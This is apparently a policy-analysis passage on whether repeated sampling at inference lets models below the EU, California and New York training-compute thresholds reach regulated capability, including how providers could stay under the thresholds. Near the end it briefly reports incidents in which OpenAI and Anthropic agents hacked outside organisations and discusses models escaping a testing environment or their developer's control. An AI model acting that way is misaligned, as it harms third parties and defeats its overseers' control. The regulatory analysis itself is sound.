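*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical study, helps to explain this. In the power law described earlier, the share of tasks still unsolved after k samples falls in proportion to k^(−b). The study analyses a simplified linear model in which the effective b rises with training before it stabilises. If b is 0.35, taking ten times as many samples cuts the unsolved share to 45% of its previous value. If more training raises b to 0.5, the same increase cuts it to 32%. In this model, training therefore improves the first answer and also makes every later one more useful. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), also a theoretical study, finds that extra samples are a better use of compute than extra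 training when the reward model is good and the task is easy, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks become harder.

McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but newer models differ in more than their training compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* sketches a similar relationship, using invented data to illustrate what its author expects. In the sketch, each model's performance rises steadily with spending and then levels off, and more capable models level off later.

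Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, measured training and repeated sampling together. They fitted two formulas to 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. One formula predicts an error score based on the negative logarithm of pass@k:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of samples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The last term shrinks towards zero as k grows, so extra samples can reduce the error by at most G. If a larger model's error is lower by more than G, no number of samples will close the gap.

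The other formula represents task difficulty with a beta distribution, and under it coverage approaches 100% for any model as k grows. In the first formula, coverage levels off at a point that depends on training, but both fit the models well enough to lead to similar advice on how to train them. Curves fitted to moderate numbers of samples therefore can't show how much training a very large number of samples could replace.

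### What ten thousand samples cost

Even where extra samples can replace training, they require additional compute at every use. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has about 91 billion parameters, because training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. A developer who trained with 10²⁵ FLOP instead would use another 9×10²⁴ FLOP.

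Suppose a user gives the smaller model a hard task and draws 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. At two FLOP per parameter per token, this takes

2 × 91 billion × 10,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOP

Dividing the 9×10²⁴ FLOP saved in training by this figure gives about 490,000 tasks, after which the smaller model has used more total compute than the larger one would have. The larger model's answers hardly affect the result, because one answer of the same length uses about one three-thousandth of the compute of the 10,000 samples.

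The calculation gives the price of the samples. It does not show that the smaller model with 10,000 answers performs as well as the larger one with a single answer. By the estimates in the earlier table, a hundred samples or fewer might be enough on suitable tasks, while on tasks that the smaller model can never solve, a million would not be. The break-even point moves in proportion:

| Samples per task | FLOP per task | Tasks before the saving is gone |
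|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8×10¹⁷ | about 50 million |
| 10,000 | 1.8×10¹⁹ | 490,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8×10²¹ | 4,900 |

If a verifier of the same size reads and rates every answer, as in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, the compute per task roughly doubles and the number of tasks halves. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general rule for two models of equal quality. The break-even volume of output is the difference in training compute divided by the difference in compute per token. Below that volume, the model that takes less compute to train but more to run uses less compute in total.

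A developer who plans for heavy sampling can also reduce the compute each sample takes by training a smaller model on more text. Roberts and colleagues compared models with the same training compute and the same inference budget. The best ones were much smaller than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests, because a smaller model can draw more samples within the same budget. They trained several such models, which did better than compute-optimal ones and still did better after a round of fine-tuning. However, all of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they measured coverage, so someone would still have to find the right answer among the samples.

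The smallest Llama 3 model shows how large the saving can be. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. By the usual formula, training took 7×10²³ FLOP, slightly less than for the model in the example, but generating each token takes only about an eleventh as much compute. With 10,000 answers per task, the break-even point would rise from 490,000 tasks to almost 6 million. The smaller model would probably need more samples to reach the same coverage, which would offset some of this saving.

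### A few valuable tasks and mass use

A service that handled a million tasks a day in this way would reach 490,000 tasks, and use up the whole saving, in about twelve hours. A company with many customers therefore does better to train more and sample less. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute at the same quality, the developer can use 10 units for each, a total of 20 instead of 101.

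More generally, if one order of magnitude of training compute replaces α orders of inference compute, total compute is lowest when the developer uses α times as much for training as for inference. At Villalobos and Atkinson's rate of 1.45 for expensive checks, training would take 59% of the total. Companies that serve a mass market therefore have a commercial reason to use a lot of compute for training, which tends to put their models over the thresholds. This argument assumes that they can predict demand and that the exchange rate still holds at their scale.

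Someone with only a few tasks has the opposite incentive. At the 40% of maximum speed assumed earlier for training, the 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOP for one task would take a single A100 chip about 41 hours, or a hundred chips less than half an hour. Generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real time could be several times longer. But a thousand such tasks would still take less than 2% of the compute used to train the smaller model, and 0.2% of the compute the user saves by not training to 10²⁵ FLOP. With an open-weight model, the user doesn't pay for the original training either.

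This asymmetry matters for misuse because a criminal or a hostile state may need only one success. Ord points out that thieves who steal a model's parameters to run a large service still face the full cost of inference, so the theft saves them little. But those who want high performance on a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons, could get it from more models than before. Davidson and colleagues note that one user's inference costs are extremely low compared with training, which lets many more people extend what a model can do.

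Inference costs are also falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability drops too fast for high inference costs to last. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Part of this decline comes from newer models that achieve more with fewer parameters, so the price of running any one model may not fall as quickly.

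How much a malicious user can gain still depends on the task. A working break-in is easy to check, so computer attacks are among the tasks where Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that extra samples can replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute. A laboratory protocol is hard to check, and for such tasks they estimate one order of magnitude. That gain would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to one at the EU threshold, but still leave it a hundredfold short of the training compute of the leading models.

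## What the EU AI Act counts

The argument's fourth premise is that the law does not count compute used for sampling, and its fifth is that nothing else in the law covers the model. Under the EU AI Act, compute used to answer users does not count towards the threshold, but compute used to generate answers for training a model usually does. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, but there is no reliable public record of it doing so for a model below 10²⁵ FLOP.

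### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Training compute is therefore only evidence of capability, and a model below the threshold can still belong to the class.

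However, the Act sets a high standard by defining high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level will change as models improve. The leading models are now trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, so a model that needs a hundred samples to perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is probably still well behind them.

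Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, suggests a lower standard. It lets the Commission designate a model with capabilities "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold", which could mean those of a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP. In case A, sampling would have to improve the model as much as multiplying its training compute by 1.25 to meet the lower standard, but by about 125 to match the leading models. Recitals help interpret a law but can't override its articles, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is right.

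A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but Article 52 lets it argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It must support this argument with evidence, including benchmark results. The Commission's guidelines also strongly advise it to describe the tools it expects the model to use and how much text the model can take in. They do not call for the number of attempts used to get each benchmark score, so a provider could make its model seem less capable relative to the leading models by reporting single-attempt results. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. Launching a mode that generates a thousand answers to each prompt might be such a change.

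No similar procedure brings smaller models to the Commission's attention. As written, Article 51 covers any model that matches the most advanced ones, and Article 52 requires the provider to report it. But the guidelines limit this duty to models that exceed the threshold and to certain modified versions of models already in the class, at least until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators. A provider whose 8×10²⁴-FLOP model rivals the most advanced models when it generates a thousand answers therefore has no clear duty to report it, and the Commission would have to identify the model itself.

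The Commission could also change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less training, which favours a lower threshold. But the definition of high-impact capabilities is tied to the leading models, whose training compute is now a hundred times the threshold, and this favours raising it. With a higher threshold, more models could gain from sampling without triggering the presumption.

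### Which operations go into the total

Recital 111 says that training compute includes activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. An annex to the Commission's guidelines turns this into a general rule that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Applied to the uses of compute that matter for sampling, the rule and its exceptions give these results:

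| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Generating answers during reinforcement learning | Not mentioned, but probably yes |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Training a larger model whose answers the model learns from | No |
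| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Generating answers for users | Not mentioned, but almost certainly no |

Discarded answers clearly count toward the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Leaving out this repeated sampling during development could greatly reduce the total. If a developer keeps one answer in ten and trains on it once, each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate, including the discarded answers, and 6 to train on, so generation accounts for 77% of the compute.

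The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to each problem and the developer adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The general rule should cover the compute used to generate these answers because it contributes directly to the model's improvement, and the example of the 100 samples supports this reading. Compute used to train a reward model does not count. The guidelines do not specify whether compute used to score answers with a reward model counts, but the general rule suggests that it should.

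Developers can fairly object that counting synthetic data makes the total depend on where the data came from. Suppose two developers train identical models on identical synthetic text, which one generated privately and the other downloaded. Only the first must count the compute used to generate it. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. But a developer close to the threshold could use this exception to stay below it by publishing its data. Failed experiments in generating data don't count either, if the developer discards their results and only people learn from them. It may be hard to distinguish a failed experiment from the discarded part of a successful one.

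The exception for distillation probably matters more. A small model can learn from the answers of one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and its developer does not have to count any of that compute. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised coverage at every number of samples they tried. Distillation and repeated sampling may therefore each make a small model more capable than its reported training compute suggests.

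The words "prior to deployment" are the strongest evidence that compute used to generate answers for users does not count. Providers must also estimate the total before the main training run begins, which they could not do if it grew with every question a customer asked. This weighs against the argument that the compute counts under the general rule because sampling "will contribute" to a model's capabilities. It is less clear whether the compute counts if a provider later trains the model on those answers. The answers would then resemble private synthetic data, but the guidelines don't discuss answers that serve both purposes.

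Training after release still counts toward the threshold, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose model starts below the threshold must therefore keep tracking its total training compute.

The total can also be imprecise, because the European Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. In case A, an estimate of 8×10²⁴ FLOP could mean a true total as high as 1.04×10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

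### Designating a model below the threshold

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute. These would count against designating a small model whose capability comes from repeated sampling. The list also includes the model's types of input and output, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and its numbers of business and individual users. The evaluation criterion also covers the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can access.

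The annex does not mention the number of samples. But every benchmark score depends on some inference budget, and nothing in the annex limits the Commission to one attempt per task. According to Recital 111, people may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. In an answer about AI agents in its FAQ on the Act, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. An agent combines a model with software that lets it act. A system that draws a thousand answers and picks one also combines a model with software, so the same reasoning could apply to it.

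One obstacle is that sampling tends to produce narrow gains. It helps most with proofs, programs and other tasks whose answers are easy to check, while the annex refers to the number of tasks a model can do and how well it adapts to new ones. A model that rivals the leading models only at finding software flaws might therefore fail a test of general capability, even though its cyber risk could be just as serious. The Commission has not published a decision showing how it would weigh a narrow but dangerous ability.

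A model can also qualify through its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular thousand-answer service could reach that number without matching the leading models on any task. The Commission would still consider the other criteria, and this route does not depend on whether sampling made the model stronger.

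The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can alert the Commission to a model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), from the rules that govern the panel, requires at least a simple majority of its members, or 31 of the 60. A researcher who showed that a cheap open-weight model could break into systems with 10,000 attempts would have to persuade at least 31 experts before the panel could issue an alert, though the Commission can act without one.

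The provider of a designated model takes on the heavier duties only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and may ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold has these duties as soon as it does so, even if the provider fails to notify the Commission. A model below the threshold can therefore be on the market for months before anyone has to assess its systemic risks. If it is an open-weight model, people will have downloaded copies by then, and the Commission can't recall those by designating the model later.

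### The model, the system and the third party

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. So a program that samples a thousand answers from a model, scores them and shows the user the best one is part of a system. The Act's heaviest duties for systems depend mainly on how the systems are used, for example in hiring or policing, rather than on how capable they are. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

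Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that builds its own model into a system still has its duties for the model, alongside any duties for the system. The model duties can apply even if the system stays in-house, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others. When one company supplies the model and another builds the system, the supplier normally remains responsible for the model and the builder for the system.

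A third party that builds on a model becomes responsible for it as its provider only by changing it substantially. As a guide, the Commission asks whether training the modified version took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Sampling changes no parameters and uses no training compute, so a third party can draw a million answers per question without becoming the model's provider.

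When a third party also trains a model further, it can be unclear who, if anyone, would have to notify the Commission. For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and another company trains it further with 2.2×10²⁴. The combined total, 1.02×10²⁵, is above the threshold. But the further training is only 28% of the original, so the second company is not the provider under the one-third test. The original developer did not do the extra training and may not know about it.

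The gap may be wider when a third party trains on filtered samples. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines define training compute as compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, which seems to exclude generating data. Suppose a company spends 3×10²⁴ FLOP generating 15 trillion tokens with someone else's 100-billion-parameter model, keeps a tenth of them and trains the model on those once. The training takes 9×10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the compute used to train the original model, well short of a third. If the original developer did the same, the generation compute would count in full towards the 10²⁵ threshold.

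### Testing a model as people will use it

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission's guidelines require risk assessment to continue for as long as the model is in use. A provider that tested a model with one attempt per task therefore can't rely only on that test if it later begins to sell results drawn from a thousand attempts per task.

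The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter covers elicitation, and the European Commission cites it among the provisions that deal with how a model behaves as an agent. Signatories should avoid underestimating a model, for example by adjusting the inference compute, tools and scaffold used in a test. They must at least match the effort of realistic misusers and test the model in conditions like those in which people will use it.

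This standard suits repeated sampling because it depends on the threat. If a criminal could make 10,000 attempts at breaking into a system, a test with one attempt does not match that effort. However, the code sets no number of attempts, and testers may disagree about how many a criminal could realistically make. The Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first. Providers that have not signed the code must still meet the Act's requirements, but can do so by other means.

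Developers also have no reason to limit testing to stay under the threshold, because compute used for evaluations doesn't count towards it. They could test a model just below the threshold with thousands of attempts per task, but the Act doesn't require this, since the duty to assess systemic risks applies only to models classified as having systemic risk.

### Whether the Act is silent on inference

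Ansari is right that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is "silent" on inference, since no amount of sampling for users can push a model over it. But the word is too strong for the Act as a whole. Providers must keep assessing risks while a model is in use, tests under the code should use realistic inference budgets, and the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities.

Ansari also describes such regimes as imposing obligations when a training run is complete. In the EU, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts if it can foresee that the model will exceed the threshold, and its duties continue after release.

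Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, list four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold, and their list supports a better version of Ansari's point. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model, or use far more inference compute than usual. The Commission's annex covers most of the first three. It counts the compute used for fine-tuning and the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer merges into a new model or starts from. Extra inference is the only one of the four for which the annex has no rule, except when the inference is used to generate training data. The Commission could respond by designating a model, but only case by case.

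### Verdicts on the four cases

In case A, the developer sells a thousand-answer mode for its own model, trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP. The presumption doesn't apply, and the compute used to answer customers can't change that. The model is still a general-purpose model, since its training compute is far above the 10²³ FLOP line for that wider category. Its provider must document how it tested the model and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request, unless the open-source exemption applies. If the thousand-answer mode came close to the leading models across many tasks, the Commission would have good grounds to designate the model, and it would know which company to hold responsible. If the mode only did as well as a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the case for designation would depend on the lower standard in Recital 111.

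The Act's coverage is weakest in case B, where a third party builds the same thousand-answer system on an open-weight model. The third party hasn't modified the model, so it is responsible only for the system, and the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The original developer remains the provider of the model. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions, it doesn't have to keep the technical documentation that the developer in case A must provide.

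The Commission could designate the open-weight model as a systemic-risk model, which would end that exemption. But the new duties would fall on the original developer, who may never have heard of the thousand-answer system and can't withdraw copies already downloaded. A criminal who runs such a system privately may have no dealings with the Commission. The duty to report serious incidents wouldn't help before designation, because it applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

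In Case C, the developer trained its model further on the best of the model's own answers. The compute for generating all the answers counts, including the discarded ones, so the fourth premise fails here. The total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP before the further training and, if the developer keeps a tenth of the answers, about 1.2×10²⁵ after it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. If it planned to generate the answers and train on them from the start, it could know this before the main training run. The model might still stay below the threshold if the developer made the synthetic data public, although the guidelines don't explain how to treat discarded answers if a developer publishes only the ones it kept.

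In case D, the threshold correctly places the model in the systemic-risk class, so its provider must evaluate it and keep assessing its risks. Testing with one attempt per task when customers will make thousands falls short of the code's standard wherever extra attempts reveal a relevant danger. For a signatory, this would be a failure to follow the code rather than a gap in the law. A provider that hasn't signed would have to convince the Commission that its own method was adequate, which would be difficult for cyber risks.

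Under EU law, the fourth premise is true in cases A and B and false in case C. Case D doesn't depend on it. The fifth premise is false as a statement about the Commission's powers, but how far it is true in practice depends on whether the Commission uses those powers.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, and Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models. There is no reliable public record of any designation or of the list. Its power to designate a small model that repeated sampling has made more capable therefore remains untested. The route through the scientific panel is newer, since the panel first met in the summer of 2026.

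The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change the classification rules. The European Commission's online text of the Act marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and there are none in Articles 51 and 52. The Omnibus does affect case B indirectly, because it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In its August 2026 announcement on enforcement, the Commission still referred providers to its existing guidelines for general-purpose models. Experts convened by its Joint Research Centre have studied other ways to classify models, and JRC (2025) describes this work as informing those guidelines.

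Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team this small is likely to prioritize the leading developers over the many models below the threshold. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

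The Act's first major enforcement test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations. The incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was studying the replies and could open formal investigations that month. These inquiries concern the safety practices of leading developers, so they provide little evidence of how the Commission would treat a model below 10²⁵ FLOP.

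The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to become able to check those declarations, including the compute figures. For a model like the one in case C, much of the total comes from answers that the developer generated privately and then discarded. Unless the Commission can inspect the developer's records, it has to rely on the developer's own count of those answers.

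## What US rules count

California and New York both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. Both laws count only the compute used to make a model, and neither lets an official regulate a smaller model because of what it can do. There is no comparable federal statute, but in June 2026 the federal government used export controls against two models over fears about cyberattacks, so it can act on a model's abilities without a compute threshold.

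### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations into US policy. Companies had to tell the federal government about the training, security and safety tests of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Commerce Department could change both thresholds without a new law. Neither threshold counted inference. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

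### What California and New York add up

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Because integer operations count, a developer can't stay below the threshold by training with integers instead of floating-point numbers.

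New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53's almost word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

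Both laws name reinforcement learning, which settles a question that the EU guidelines leave open. Computing "for" reinforcement learning naturally covers generating the model's answers as well as adjusting its parameters. By the usual formulas, generating the answers takes a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute if the developer trains once on every answer, and a larger share if it discards some.

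Neither law mentions synthetic data, and neither has anything like the EU's annex on how to count computation. Computation used to generate training data is arguably part of the computation for the fine-tuning that follows. The word "include" suggests that the list is not complete, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes. But one of those purposes is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which favours a narrower count. A developer near the threshold therefore can't be sure whether to count the computation used to generate its data.

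The laws don't mention distillation either. An earlier New York State Senate text had a separate category for models produced by distillation. Other models counted as frontier models only if their computing had cost more than $100 million. The amended law dropped both provisions, and without the distillation category, New York has no rule aimed at small models that get their abilities from large ones.

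Computing power used to answer users doesn't count in either state. Both definitions cover a model that "was trained" with a given amount of computing power, and answering a question doesn't train the model. If the developer later trains on those answers, it is unclear whether the computing power used to generate them counts, as with other synthetic data.

### Who has to do what

The heavier duties depend on revenue as well as compute. They apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer only has to report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts such as the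 model's intended uses. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train a model well above the compute threshold without having to assess its risks.

Both laws are also unclear about models with more than one developer. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. If one company trains a model with 8×10²⁵ FLOP and another trains it further with 2.2×10²⁵, the finished model took 1.02×10²⁶ FLOP and seems to be a frontier model. Neither company used that much itself, so arguably neither is a frontier developer. The wording could also mean that the second company takes on the original total, since the definition covers changes to "a preceding foundation model".

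### Who can move the line

In California, only the legislature can change the definition. The state's Department of Technology must review it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but can only make recommendations. In New York, starting in January 2028, an office within the Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the law.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, had urged California to plan for updates. In comments on a draft report by the state's expert working group, it warned that inference scaling, distillation and better algorithms might mean that "models below the threshold merit inclusion". SB 53 provides for regular reviews but not for a quick response to their findings.

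The review is also likely to favour training compute. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition based on inference would do badly on all of these, because a developer doesn't know before training how many samples its customers will draw, and outsiders usually can't count them.

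California's legislature knew that the threshold might miss dangerous models. It wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Until then, the law only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models. New York's office can write regulations to carry out the state's law, but nothing in the text lets it change who the law covers. Ord was therefore right that SB 53, unlike the EU Act, provides no way to classify a model by its capabilities.

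### Inference budgets in risk assessments

Neither law requires developers to consider inference budgets. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice. New York's law requires this explanation to be "in detail". But the developer chooses the tests, and neither law specifies how many attempts or tokens a model should get, so a developer could test with one attempt per task and still comply.

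Inference budgets may matter indirectly, because a developer must follow its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to testing a model with as many attempts as a realistic attacker would make, testing with only one attempt breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Reporting a low single-attempt score could also count as a misleading statement about risk if the developer knew that the risk was much higher with a thousand attempts, although both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's office may add reporting requirements by regulation, a power it could probably use to require developers to disclose the inference budget behind each result.

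The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out part of the cyber threat from repeated sampling. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Cyberattacks count only when the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who generates 10,000 candidate attacks, picks one that works and directs its use is supervising the attack, so a developer may not have to assess that danger. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts even if a person directs the work.

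A large frontier developer must publish a risk summary when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, so launching a mode that generates a thousand answers to a question might require a new one. But the developer's own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial, and the developer could reasonably argue that the mode changes only the software around the model.

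### The executive order and export controls of June 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the order as a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least for national security. The framework is meant to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

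The focus on national security suggests that agencies choose models for review based on the models' capabilities. The criteria could also involve compute, but no reliable public account of them exists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still refusing to release details in early November. Because the reviews are voluntary, agencies could presumably ask to test a small model that becomes dangerous when sampled many times, but its developer could refuse.

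The Commerce Department's use of export controls that month is a clearer example of action based on a judgment of what models can do. According to the Lawfare article, the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, attributes the restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5 to growing concern about cybersecurity. The government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company withdrew the models from everyone to avoid accidentally breaking the order. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) links the administration's wider change of attitude to Mythos's announcement in April and its "unprecedented cyber capabilities".

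In principle, the government could use the same power against a model with much less training compute. But Mythos and Fable 5 were leading models from a leading company, so the case doesn't show that officials would notice a smaller model that needed 10,000 samples to become dangerous. The method also works only if someone can withdraw access, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model. And a developer can't predict when such an order will come, though it can estimate its training compute before it starts training.

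### The FRONTIER Act

Several proposals would put federal rules into law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft adopts many of the state laws' safety provisions but would block state laws on AI model development for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the federal definition could replace California's.

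The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an Obernolte bill dated 22 July, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts almost the same kinds of compute as the state laws. An official in the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. The official is supposed to set it so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. If sampling made models below 10²⁶ dangerous, covering them would require a lower threshold, which the official could not set.

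The bill does more about changes after training. It counts a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, as a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A mode that samples a thousand answers per question could qualify, under criteria the Commerce Department would write. The department would also set minimum requirements for the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, and these could presumably cover inference budgets. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons beyond what is publicly available, even when a person directs the attack. These provisions apply only to models above the training-compute threshold.

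Its definition of a large developer would require more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Training, security and evaluation count towards the spending figure, but the definition does not list the cost of running models for customers. A company that spent little on training and heavily on sampling for its customers could therefore stay below both the spending test and the compute threshold.

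### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over 10²⁵

In June, Anthropic proposed a threshold ten times lower, in a framework that called for mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Quartz, 2026). Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill represents the June proposals.

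Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test developers and their models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would therefore use compute to determine which models get tested and judged risk to determine which ones the government may block. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

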